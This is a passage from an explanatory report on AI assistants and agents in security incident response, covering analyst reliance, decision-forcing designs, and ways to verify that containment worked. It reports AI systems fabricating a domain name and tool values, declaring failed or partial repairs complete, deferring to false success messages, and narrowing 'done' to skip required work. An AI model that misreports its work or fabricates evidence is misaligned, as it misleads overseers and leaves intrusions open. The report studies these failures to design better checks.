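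Some of the deletions reflect analysts' knowledge that the Companion didn't have. Analysts closed 26 of its 40 uncertain tickets as benign, and 15 of those involved the same alert about a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that can make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up such tunnels. The Companion had no record of how common this was, so it treated each tunnel as unusual.

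In eight of the ten malicious cases, the analysts also lowered the verdict. In the other two, the action was unnecessary because the user's account was already disabled or the traffic already blocked. In seven tickets, the Companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the Companion. In that ticket, the alert included a link to a known piece of malware as background, and the Companion wrote as if that malware were on the computer. The other six were matters of judgement.

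The analysts deleted actions but never added or strengthened one. They may have been right every time, since most alerts are false. But if some of the tickets were real intrusions, deleting the action in those cases was under-reliance, and nobody independently investigated the tickets to find out. Under-reliance matters for containment because, in the earlier payment server example, wrongly rejecting 12% of correct isolations was enough to cancel the benefit of human review.

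### Screenshots, reuse and accuracy

The first version of the Companion reported its search results as text. The results were correct, but analysts would not accept them, and one insisted on repeating the searches by hand. Analysts always attached screenshots of their sources to their own reports, so the researchers had the software open the page behind each search and attach a screenshot.

The screenshots seemed to matter because they made checking easy. A language model can make up a search result in text, but the Companion's model could not produce images, so it could not have made up a screenshot. An analyst could glance at the screenshot instead of repeating the search, much as participants in the maze studies could glance at a highlighted path.

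The numbers are consistent with this explanation but provide little support for it, because only three tickets date from before the screenshots were added. The median similarity between the draft and the filed report rose from 50% for those tickets to 96.7% afterwards, and analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of the 105 later tickets. The small number of early tickets could be a sign of reluctance, since the Companion had been available for four weeks, but analysts may also have needed time to get used to it. Many of them later wrote their own instructions for how it should investigate and lay out its reports, and this was also associated with greater reuse.

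A screenshot also proves only what a page displayed. In the malware link case, the Companion looked up the file in a public database. A screenshot of the result would have been genuine, even though nothing connected the file to the university's computer.

Reuse also doesn't show that a report was accurate. An analyst who believes a false draft and files it unchanged produces 100% reuse. Even a complete rewrite scores about 50%, because two accounts of the same incident share many names and addresses. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that the drafts influenced the analysts, who were therefore not independent judges of accuracy.

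The researchers recorded one fabrication, a suspicious domain name that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered it by asking the Companion where the name had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts remained vigilant, but the record would not include any fabrications that nobody noticed. The SOC's managers had given only more experienced analysts access, to reduce the risk of missed errors, so the result may not apply to novices like those who accepted written rationales uncritically in Rajhans's experiment.

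Having another AI model check the evidence may not solve this problem, because language models can also defer to false evidence. Liu and Gao asked models to look for vulnerabilities in computer code and gave them notes from an analysis program, some of them deliberately false. False notes that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

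Telling models to treat the notes sceptically did not reliably help. When the notes were falsely reassuring, verifying each one in a separate step and then showing the model which were false raised accuracy by 12 points for one model. A second model gained less, and its gain could have been due to chance. The task was auditing code, so the results may not carry over to incident response. If they do, a checking model would be more likely to miss a false statement that an account has no other open sessions than a false statement that it has another open session.

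### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also change when people see the advice. A cognitive forcing function is a feature, such as a checklist or a required pause, that interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such functions in an online experiment with 199 participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

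Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first and could then revise it, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The researchers combined the results for these last three designs. For the choice of ingredient to remove, the results were:

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
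|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its explanation found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. The forcing designs raised this to 27%, which was still much worse than having no AI.

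Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without forcing, so if people did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that, when the AI was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with 72% when they saw the explanation immediately. In a SOC, that difference would mean more rejections of correct containment actions.

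The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. No group saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so the fall from 49% to 8% is the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. Participants who trusted the AI more were more likely to choose the wrong ingredient when using it, and they gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. On the full task, which included choosing the best substitute, only people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited significantly.

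Newer results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises a later experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people less inclined towards effortful thinking. It also describes a test in which showing people only part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better.

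A warning might be a simpler remedy. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found in three experiments with simulated medical diagnoses that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. The tissue samples and diseases were fictitious, so participants had no expertise to help them catch the AI's mistakes. An experienced analyst knows more but may pay less attention to a warning after seeing it hundreds of times.

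Another limit of this research, according to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), is that most studies of over-reliance use multiple-choice questions with a right answer. A responder, however, may have several defensible choices and can accept part of a recommendation, for example by disabling the employee's account but leaving the payment server online.

In a SOC, the responder could decide first by writing down which machines and accounts she thinks are affected before she sees the agent's recommendation. If she lists the laptop and the account, and the agent also recommends isolating the payment server, she knows which claim to check. A less demanding approach is to give her a fixed set of questions to work through. Ndichu and colleagues cite several studies, including fieldwork in a SOC, in which an explicit structure for investigations made analysts more consistent.

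Both approaches take time. In the earlier example, isolating the payment server could wait for a review, so the responder has time to form her own judgement first. She should isolate the laptop immediately and form her judgement afterwards, because that action could not be delayed.

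## How can a system check that containment worked?

After a responder approves a containment action and software carries it out, someone still has to find out whether the intruder has lost access. A statement such as "the account is contained" can mean any of five things, from the weakest claim to the strongest:

1. The security product accepted the command.
2. The control is in place.
3. A source independent of the control shows its effect.
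4. Every known route of access is closed.
5. All of this still holds hours or days later.

Each claim can be true while the next one is false. In the finance employee's case, they would mean the following for three common actions:

| | Isolate the laptop | Disable the account | Block the intruder's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command accepted | The console lists the isolation as pending | The directory returns no error | The management software saves the rule |
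| Control in place | The endpoint agent reports that it is blocking traffic | Every directory server lists the account as disabled | Every firewall is applying the rule, and no earlier rule overrides it |
| Independent effect | Other machines cannot connect to the laptop, and the network switch records traffic only to the security service | The email service and the payment server refuse new sign-ins | A router beyond the firewall records no traffic to the address |
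| Known routes closed | The intruder has no session on the payment server or any other machine | No session, token or other stolen credential still works | The intruder's other addresses are blocked too, including for laptops outside the office |
| Still holds later | The laptop is still isolated after a restart | Nobody has re-enabled the account, and the intruder has no new one | The rule has not expired, and the intruder has not moved to a new address |

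An independent check matters because one fault can affect both a control and its report. If an intruder has tampered with the endpoint agent, the agent may fail to isolate the laptop and still report success. The network switch does not depend on the agent, so its records can reveal the failure.

### What a "Succeeded" status means

Security products mostly report the status of the containment command. Microsoft's *MachineAction resource type* lists six statuses for a response action in Defender for Endpoint: Pending, InProgress, Succeeded, Failed, TimeOut and Cancelled. Microsoft defines these as statuses of the command, so "Succeeded" doesn't mean that the intruder is gone.

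Other vendors use these statuses. Cisco's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* describes a prewritten step that isolates a machine through Microsoft's product, and the only check it lists afterwards is whether the request succeeded. Palo Alto Networks' *Microsoft Defender Advanced Threat Protection Get Machine Action Status* describes a playbook that queries an action repeatedly. Repeated queries suit an action that takes time to finish, but they still rely on Microsoft's own record of it.

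Software can also misread the record. In an example in Microsoft's *Get machineAction object*, a program requests the record of an isolation and receives it with the code "200 OK". The code means only that the server found the record. The result of the isolation is in a separate status field, which could contain "Failed" even when the code is "200 OK". Here the status is "Succeeded", but the scope is "Selective", and selective isolation can leave email and chat open. A program that checked only the status could mistake this selective isolation for full isolation.

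In a large attack, containment can fail even earlier, because the product may not accept every command. Microsoft's *Isolate machine API* limits calls to 100 a minute and 1,500 an hour. An organisation isolating 2,000 laptops this way would need more than an hour, and its software would have to track which requests had been accepted.

### Two cases of incomplete containment

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects internet traffic for other organisations, has described a containment that it wrongly believed was complete. In October 2023, intruders obtained Cloudflare credentials by breaking into Okta, which manages sign-ins for its customers. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues) said Cloudflare's prompt response had "enabled containment". However, *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas) later reported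 that Cloudflare had failed to replace four of the thousands of leaked credentials because staff mistakenly believed they were unused.

In mid-November an intruder used some of them to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database. The intruder then created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, as a way back in if Cloudflare removed the stolen service account. (A service account is one that software uses.)

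An automated alert reached Cloudflare's security team at 16:00 UTC on 23 November. The team disabled the service account at 16:35, found and disabled the intruder's own account at 17:23, and blocked the intruder's known addresses at 21:31. The last known activity was at 10:44 the next morning, more than 13 hours after the block. The intruder had also installed Sliver, a program for controlling a machine remotely, which Cloudflare removed at 11:59. Prince and colleagues don't say which route the intruder used in those last hours. Nothing in their write-up suggests that any of the three commands failed, so the commands probably did not cover every route.

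Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials and examined 4,893 systems. CrowdStrike, a security firm it brought in, found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

The second case involves Trivy, a free security scanner from Aqua Security. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers stole a privileged access token from Trivy's automation in late February 2026. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, so the attackers still had access. On 19 March, the attackers published a version of Trivy that stole passwords and keys from the systems it ran on. The team reported containing this attack in about three hours. On 22 March, the attackers published two more malicious versions and some of Aqua's internal code.

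Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* dates those two versions to 01:26 UTC on 23 March, about nine hours later than Aqua does. Docker, whose public library hosted them, also asked Aqua to confirm that it had revoked the credentials.

A public vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), suggests how the attackers may have kept their access after 1 March. The team did not revoke all the old credentials at once, and replacing them took a few days. According to the record, the attackers may have used a still-valid old token during that time to read the new secrets.

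If that is what happened, testing the old credentials afterwards would not have revealed the problem, because the attackers could have held a new credential even if every old one had been revoked. Cloudflare's mistake would have been easier to catch, because testing every leaked credential, including those staff thought were unused, would have found four that still worked. To avoid the problem OSV describes, an organisation has to revoke all the old credentials before it issues new ones, or issue the new ones somewhere the old ones can't reach. Revoking everything first may interrupt legitimate services, which adds to the disruption that containment causes.

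Both companies discovered the gap because someone noticed that the intruder had come back. The cases therefore show how containment can be incomplete but not how often it is.

### Delayed revocation

The same problem can arise within an hour on a single account. In the finance employee's case, a responder revoked her sessions at 02:20, but the intruder's access token still gives access to her email until 03:15. If the responder resets her password at 02:25 and has the reset link sent to her email, the intruder can read the link.

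A check has to allow for this delay. If the intruder is still reading email at 02:25, the revocation hasn't necessarily failed, but if they still have access at 03:20, something is wrong. For applications that support continuous access evaluation, Microsoft allows up to 15 minutes for revocation to take effect, so the responder should suspect a problem from 02:35.

A record can also be out of date even though the control already works. Large organisations keep copies of their directory on several servers, and one copy may list an account as enabled for a while after another server has disabled it. This stale copy is harmless if the email service already refuses the account. However, an intruder with a live access token can use its remaining 55 minutes to copy messages. A responder who cannot accept that risk needs to take a further action, such as blocking the intruder's address at the email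 service until 03:15.

### A procedure for verification

These problems suggest a procedure with seven steps:

1. **Write the postcondition before acting.** It should state what must stop and what must keep working. For example, the account must have no live session anywhere, and the payment server must still accept payments. Someone who writes it afterwards may simply describe whatever the console happens to show.
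2. **Record the starting state.** If another machine can connect to the laptop before isolation and can't afterwards, isolation probably made the difference. If it could never connect, the failed connection afterwards is no evidence.
3. **Execute the action.** The system should give each request an identifier, so that it can match the result to the request and recognise a repeat.
4. **Check by read-only queries.** These read logs, session lists and settings without changing them, so the system can safely repeat them.
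5. **Wait for delayed updates.** Each check needs a deadline based on the longest expected delay, such as 03:15 for the email token.
6. **Return true, false or unknown.** A missing log or a server that doesn't answer means unknown.
7. **Retry, undo or escalate.** The system can retry if the result is false and repeating the action is harmless. It should undo an action that hit the wrong target or stopped something that had to keep working. If the result is still unknown at the deadline, a person should investigate.

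Suppose the responder disables the finance employee's account, revokes her sessions and isolates her laptop at 02:20. The checks might give these results:

| Postcondition | 02:25 | 03:20 |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop communicates only with the security service | True | True |
| Every directory server lists the account as disabled | Unknown: one server has not answered | True |
| The account has no session on the payment server | False: the 02:16 session is still open | True: the responder ended it at 02:26 |
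| No access token for her email is still valid | False: one lasts until 03:15 | True |
| The payment server accepts payments | True | True |
| **Overall** | **False** | **True** |

The overall result is true if every part is true, false if any part is false, and unknown otherwise. The two false results at 02:25 need different responses because the responder can end the payment server session immediately, while the token will expire by itself.

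Some useful tests change the system they are checking. Trying the stolen password directly tests whether the account is closed, but it opens a new session if containment has failed. Either way, the attempt adds an entry to the sign-in log that another analyst could mistake for the intruder's. A system should therefore read the records first, and anyone who runs such a test should label it and close any session it opens.

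### Checking before a retry

A system may also have to check an action because the reply to its command never arrived. If a request to block an address times out, the firewall may or may not have added the rule. Sending the request again could create a duplicate rule, and the address would stay blocked if staff later removed only one. Isolating a laptop twice is usually harmless, but resetting a password twice can leave the employee with a password that no longer works.

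Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a remedy for AI agents. They distinguish four kinds of failure: a request times out after the server has received it, a change takes effect but isn't visible yet, only part of the change happens, or another process has altered the system in the meantime. Their software sits between the agent and its tools. If the reply to a command is ambiguous, the software waits briefly and runs a read-only check on the postcondition:

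- If the result is true, it reports success and doesn't repeat the command.
- If the result is false, it repeats the command once.
- If the result is unknown, it waits and checks again, as long as it has attempts left.

Each command also carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. The key depends partly on the agent's identity and the time period, so if a second agent sent the same command, or the same agent retried it in a later period, the key would be different and the server would treat the command as new.

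The tests used two simulated office tasks, not security incidents. In one, an agent built on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The researchers introduced faults at three rates and ran each combination 25 times, with and without the checks:

| Task and fault rate | Success without checks | Success with checks | Duplicate effects without checks | Duplicate effects with checks |
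|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

Checking reduced duplicates in all six settings. By Mansoor and colleagues' own figures, the reduction was statistically significant at the usual 5% level in only four of them, though they call it significant in all six. In a separate run on the customer task, the agent succeeded about 58% of the time when it retried without checking, 80% when it checked but never retried, and 72% when it checked before retrying, so most of the benefit came from the check. A retry can fix a real failure, but it also creates another opportunity for a fault.

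The published method would need changes to suit containment. It runs a check only when the reply is ambiguous, so it would miss the most dangerous failure, in which a command succeeds but the intruder keeps access. A containment system should check after every reply. The method also returns "failure" if the result is still unknown when the attempts run out. A responder who sees "failure" might take a more disruptive step, such as isolating the payment server, when the real problem is a missing log.

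A postcondition can also leave something out. The one for the paper's customer task requires an active status and an activation time but doesn't cover the welcome message, so an agent could satisfy it after sending two messages or none. An engineer has to write each postcondition by hand, and a containment check that leaves out the email session would have the same kind of gap.

### Recording approval and execution separately

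A single status such as "approved" or "closed" may not show whether anything happened on the network. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a response system for schools and universities that records approval and execution separately. Fixed rules determine the severity and the playbook, and a language model only gives advice. An administrator approves or rejects medium-risk actions, and a separate component changes the firewall. If the firewall returns an error, the record shows both the administrator's approval and the technical failure.

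The system checks its list of protected addresses when it processes the alert and again immediately before it executes an action. If someone adds the payment server to the list after a responder approves a block, the second check should prevent the block.

If the system crashes while executing an action, it restarts and looks for the expected firewall rule instead of running the action again. If it finds the rule, it marks the incident as complete. If it can't verify the rule, it puts the incident in SAFETY_HOLD until a person reviews it. Huynh and colleagues tested one case of each kind, and both worked as intended. Two cases on a single laboratory computer show that the design can work but not how reliable it is.

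Finding the rule also confirms only that the control is in place, and the intruder may be using another address. A hold prevents duplicate rules but doesn't stop an attack, so an intruder may stay connected while the incident waits for review. If an action is harmless to repeat, such as isolating a laptop, the system could repeat it immediately and also ask for a review.

The record also needs a separate entry for verification. For the finance employee's account, the record at 02:25 would show that the responder approved the action, that the commands succeeded and that verification returned false. A ticket that recorded only the approval and the successful commands could lead the next shift to close the incident.

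### How much a passed check proves

Checks also make mistakes, so a result of "true" makes success more likely without proving it. Suppose that 90% of a company's containment actions work. Its check passes 95% of the actions that worked and, wrongly, 20% of those that failed. (These figures are hypothetical.) For 1,000 actions, the results would be:

| | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|
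| 900 actions that worked | 855 | 45 |
| 100 actions that failed | 20 | 80 |

Of the 875 actions that pass, 855 worked, so a pass raises the probability of success from 90% to about 97.7%. By Bayes' rule:

0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.977

A failed check lowers the probability that containment worked to 45 out of 125, or 36%. That is low enough to require a response but high enough that the responder should look again before doing something more disruptive.

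The probability that containment worked, given a passed check, depends on how often containment actions work overall. Against a skilled intruder with several ways in, perhaps only 60% of actions work, and a passed check raises the probability to only about 88%.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Starting from the original 90%, two passes from equally good independent checks raise the probability that containment worked to about 99.5%. Querying the same console twice adds almost nothing, because both results share any cause of error. An AI agent's statement that containment worked can be false, so it can't replace either check.

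### Why silence is weak evidence

Seeing no suspicious activity after isolating a laptop can be weak evidence that the isolation worked, because an intruder who still has access may also do nothing for a while. Suppose successful isolation always produces an hour of silence, and an intruder who still has access stays quiet for an hour 80% of the time. An hour of silence is then only 1.25 times as likely after success as after failure, so it raises a 90% probability of success to about 92%.

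Intruders can stay quiet for much longer than an hour. Between 17 and 20 November 2023, the intruder in Cloudflare's systems was inactive for almost 67 hours, apart from a brief session, apparently to test that the access still worked. Cloudflare had not yet detected the intrusion, so containment did not cause the pause. A team that had disabled an account on the 17th and watched the logs over the weekend could easily have concluded that the intruder was gone.

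An isolated laptop may also show no suspicious activity because it has stopped reporting. Microsoft's isolation keeps the laptop connected to the security service, so a working endpoint agent should still send regular signals. If those signals arrive and show no suspicious activity, that is weak evidence that containment worked. If no signals arrive, the check should return "unknown".

A blocked attempt is much better evidence. Suppose the switch records that the laptop keeps trying to reach the intruder's server and never gets a reply. If this happens in 60% of successful isolations and 5% of failed ones, it is 12 times as likely after success, and seeing it raises the probability that the isolation worked from 90% to about 99%. It also shows that the intruder's program is still running, so somebody has to remove it before reconnecting the laptop.

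### What happens without verification

In work outside security, Darvishi (2026), in *From Sensors to Silicon*, built a small self-repairing computer that runs AI models close to a sensor, and measured the effect of leaving verification out. When the computer detects a fault, it can switch to another sensor, reset its hardware or move its work to the cloud. It counts a repair as successful only if the service works again, the device has reached the requested configuration and the repair has had its expected physical effect.

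To test this step, Darvishi used repair commands that completed normally but were deliberately ineffective or only partly effective. With verification, 1.1% of the recoveries the system accepted were false, meaning the device had not recovered, compared with 7.4% without verification. These rates depend on how many ineffective commands the test included. Darvishi also reports 1.1% for the ordinary recovery test, so it is unclear which runs the comparison covers.

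The experiment was very different from intrusion response. It used a single device and faults that Darvishi introduced. Some imitated malicious software, but none could respond to a repair by switching to another account or hiding. Darvishi also assumed that the part of the device that ran the checks was sound, whereas an intruder may tamper with an endpoint agent or delete logs. The experiment supports the general point that a completed command can leave the problem in place, but its error rates don't measure how often containment fails.

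Verification was also much faster than it can be in a SOC, although it still took up much of each repair. Switching sensors took a median of 213 milliseconds, including 132 for verification. In the finance employee's case, the last check cannot pass until 03:15, 55 minutes after the responder revokes her sessions.

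## How well do AI systems judge their own containment?

After isolating a laptop, an AI agent can conclude that the attack is contained either by predicting it from what isolation normally does or by observing it, for example by finding that the network switch no longer records traffic from the laptop to other machines. The agent can make the prediction before it acts, which helps it choose an action. But the prediction would be the same whether or not the isolation worked, so it isn't evidence of success.

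### A recovery state that can only improve

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) describes an agent that plans a response by predicting its effects. It tracks six true-or-false values:

- The attack is contained.
- The defenders know its scope and severity.
- They have preserved the evidence.
- They have removed the intruder's access.
- They have hardened the system against a repeat.
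- They have restored services.

For each action, a language model reads the logs, the previous values and the action, then predicts the next values. Its prompt allows a value to change only from false to true.

Like the planner from Hammar and colleagues, the agent looks ahead from three candidate actions. It simulates three complete recoveries for each, and a simulation ends when all six values are true. Because the rule prevents any value from returning to false, a simulated recovery contains at most six effective actions. Without the rule, a model whose predictions flipped back and forth could keep a simulation running indefinitely.

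But a real intruder can undo progress. Suppose the agent isolates the finance employee's laptop at 02:20 and sets "contained" to true. At 02:31 the intruder uses the stolen password to open a new session on the payment server. The value should now be false, but the prompt doesn't let the agent change it back. A separate prompt tells the model to choose actions that turn false values true, so the agent also has little reason to attempt containment again.

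The full system does use new observations. The agent predicts the type and priority of the alerts that should follow an action. If the actual alerts differ significantly, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 revises the agent's guess about the intruder's tactics, and the agent plans again with the new alerts in its history. This could lead it to a better action against the payment server session. But the published procedure revises this guess about tactics, not the value for containment, and it stops once the agent estimates that all six values are true.

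The comparison can also miss an intruder who returns. An alert's type and priority don't identify a machine, so a familiar alert from the payment server could match a prediction made about the laptop. The agent is worst at predicting alerts during normal activity, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.57, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 for the four most common combinations of attack tactics. The comparison is therefore weakest when the agent needs to confirm that containment succeeded, because the network should then return to normal activity.

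The model predicted all six values correctly in 98% of 17,600 test cases, but the correct answers came from a dataset of written examples, not from checks on a network. In a test on recorded incidents, the agent recovered up to 23% faster than larger general-purpose models. GPT-5.2 revised the agent's guesses and also judged which actions were effective, so a consistent error in its judgement could affect both steps. Removing the revision step made only a modest difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that the recoveries, typically five actions long, were too short to show its value. Intruders in recorded incidents can't react, so the test doesn't show how the agent would handle one who came back.

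An organisation could keep the one-way values for simulation and store the observed state separately. Checks on the postcondition would set the observed state, which could return to false at any time.

An agent that observes the system can recover from a wrong diagnosis. In *SREGym* (2026), a test in which agents repair faults in running software, the repair rate after a wrong initial diagnosis ranged from 22% to 62%, depending on the agent. Some agents applied a standard fix that happened to work. Others saw that the fault remained and tried another explanation.

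### Suppressing an attack and blocking its return

*STAIR* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a response system that stores the affected machines, the attack steps and the responses in a graph, which it updates after every action. A language model reads the graph and judges which of the six stages used by Gao and colleagues are complete. The system can return to containment from a later stage if a new alert shows that the intruder is active again.

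Separate software checks conditions before and after each action, such as whether a malicious process is still running, and labels the action effective, ineffective or high-risk. The planning model has no access to these checks, so it can't tailor its actions to pass them. The labels from training incidents help it choose actions in later incidents, but during an incident the model itself still determines when a stage is complete.

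The researchers built 44 simulated incidents. They used 30 to develop the system and 14 to test it, and ran each method ten times on each test incident. They mainly compared the system with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, running on three models. They also adapted the lookahead planner from Hammar and colleagues and retrained SecLoop, a system that learns from the results of its actions.

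| Method | Overall score | Recovery | Attack suppressed | Repeat blocked | Actions that executed | Actions with verified progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAIR (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 92% | 34% |
| Claude Code (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 83% | 14% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 82% | 13% |
| Claude Code (Kimi K3) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 86% | 14% |
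| Hammar and colleagues' planner | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 77% | 26% |
| SecLoop | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 18% | 20% |

"Attack suppressed" measures whether the response stopped the attacker from achieving their goals. "Repeat blocked" measures whether the same attack fails when the researchers run it again. In the finance employee's case, ending the intruder's session on the payment server would suppress the attack, but the stolen password would still allow a repeat. Changing the password would block the repeat but might leave the existing session open.

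In one incident, Claude Code with DeepSeek deleted a file that the attack had created but left open the file upload route that the attack had used. A check immediately after the deletion would have passed, but the file reappeared when the researchers repeated the attack.

The gap between the last two columns shows that a completed command is weak evidence of progress. Claude Code with DeepSeek executed 83% of its actions, but only 14% made verified progress. Some of the others were presumably investigations, which aren't meant to change anything, so a low figure isn't necessarily a fault. When the researchers removed STAIR's main components, verified progress rose to 42% of actions, but the recovery score fell to 0.53.

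STAIR's advantage over Claude Code on the same model may come largely from its database of actions that worked in development incidents. Twelve of the 14 test incidents belonged to attack families that also appeared in development. Without the database, STAIR's overall score was 0.83, slightly below Claude Code's 0.86.

A second environment, CAGE4, provides better evidence for the rest of the design. It simulates a company network in which the attacker and ordinary users remain active during the response. STAIR ran without its database and incurred 28.8% fewer penalty points than Claude Code with DeepSeek, doing better in 42 of 50 paired runs. It still incurred 63% of the penalty points that accumulated with no defence.

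### Who decides when the work is done?

One STAIR run involved Shellshock, a flaw in a widely used command program that lets an attacker run commands on a server. The scores for suppressing the attack and blocking a repeat both reached 1.00. The benchmark also required an audit of the list of users allowed to run commands as administrator, but the model did not identify this as part of the task, and the agent never did it.

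An attack test couldn't have revealed this omission, because the audit matters for other attacks. In this run, the model inferred from the evidence what counted as "done", and its definition differed from the one the benchmark's designers wrote down. A company may reasonably decide that containment is complete tonight and leave the audit until tomorrow. But the company has to make that decision itself, because an agent that defines when its own work is complete can meet that definition by leaving something out.

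*InfraBench* (2026) includes a similar case, based on a real outage at a university computing centre. A rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a registry of trusted machines. Some agents stopped when they saw the status "approved" and never checked the security key behind it, so the fault remained. The better attempts passed 14 of 15 checks and restored the service. A user would have considered the problem solved, but the centre's operators would not have, because a marker still showed the incident as open.

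### How often do agents falsely report success?

Most measurements come from outside security. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer service conversations in which agents handled flight changes, returns or phone problems. Advani defined a false success as a failed task that the agent's final message described as complete, such as a refund that wasn't in the database. Advani also examined agents working with personal apps such as email and payments, where each agent recorded "success" or "fail" in a database.

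*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on repairing faults in running business applications. After an agent declared the repair complete, the researchers monitored the service for three minutes under continuing traffic. They also restarted the affected part or triggered the fault again to see whether the repair lasted.

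| Task | Models | How often agents reported success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail customer service | 8, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 45–48% of failures |
| Telecom customer service | The same 8 | 3% of failures |
| Personal apps | 4 older models, including GPT-4o | 76% of failures with a recorded status |
| Services with several faults | 10 current models | 92% of partial repairs (549 of 595) |

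In the customer service tests, the rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

These rates don't give the chance that a particular report of success is false, because most tasks succeeded. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 12% of success claims were false in the airline and retail tests, compared with 0.4% in telecom.

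Newer models have not eliminated the problem. In about 40% of the failures that Fu and colleagues recorded, an agent declared success while the service was still performing outside its normal limits. Sometimes the repair was correct but had not yet taken full effect. An agent that closed the finance employee's case at 02:25, when the token for her email was valid until 03:15, would be making the same mistake.

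More reasoning helped little. For eight of the models, the average pass rate was 39% at the lowest reasoning setting and 44% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance. Extra checking by the agent wasn't associated with better results either. Among runs that included the full repair, those with nine or more read-only checks afterwards passed 52% of the time, compared with 63% for those with fewer than five. This may be because harder cases prompted more checks, but many agents also kept making changes after a correct repair, and some undid it.

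### Trusting a tool that reports success

An agent can report a false success because a tool gave it false information. As noted earlier, Liu and Gao found that language models checking code defer to false assurances more than to false alarms. That finding is relevant here because "isolation succeeded" is an assurance.

Liu and Gao's results suggest that the models could often have caught the false assurances if they had checked them. While auditing code, one DeepSeek model disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When the researchers asked it separately to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Showing the contradicting line of code next to an assurance didn't help unless the model also had to check the claim. One Qwen model showed the opposite pattern, disputing false assurances more often than false alarms.

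Agents using containment tools would probably also defer to false assurances, but the size of the effect may differ, and the study did not test such tools. In the study, the code that refuted each false assurance was already in the model's prompt. A false "Succeeded" from a security console may appear without any contrary evidence, so the agent would have to query another system to find the error. That could make deference worse, although an agent that can run such queries has a remedy that the code auditors lacked. The researchers also tested deliberately false notes, whereas most success messages from a working console are true.

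Experiments with faulty tools support the same conclusion. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), six models recognised that something was wrong in 91.3% of trials in which a tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% of trials in which it returned a plausible but wrong value. Telling the agents to check after every call didn't eliminate this difference. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication, typically because the agent accepted bad data the first time it saw it.

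*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that AI agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10% to 25% of cases. Adding a sentence naming a failure state to the prompt reduced this about tenfold, and agents usually reported a failure honestly when the tool explicitly reported it. A containment tool should therefore return "failed" or "unknown" rather than an empty result. This can't help when an intruder has tampered with the endpoint agent and the tool wrongly reports success.

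### What each check makes independent

A check adds most when it doesn't depend on whatever misled the agent. The main remedies differ in which part of the judgement they separate from it:

| Remedy | What becomes independent | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | The interpretation | Both models read the same false record |
| Another data source | The evidence | Both sources miss the same machine, or an intruder has altered both |
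| A deterministic check | The decision rule | The rule's author left something out |
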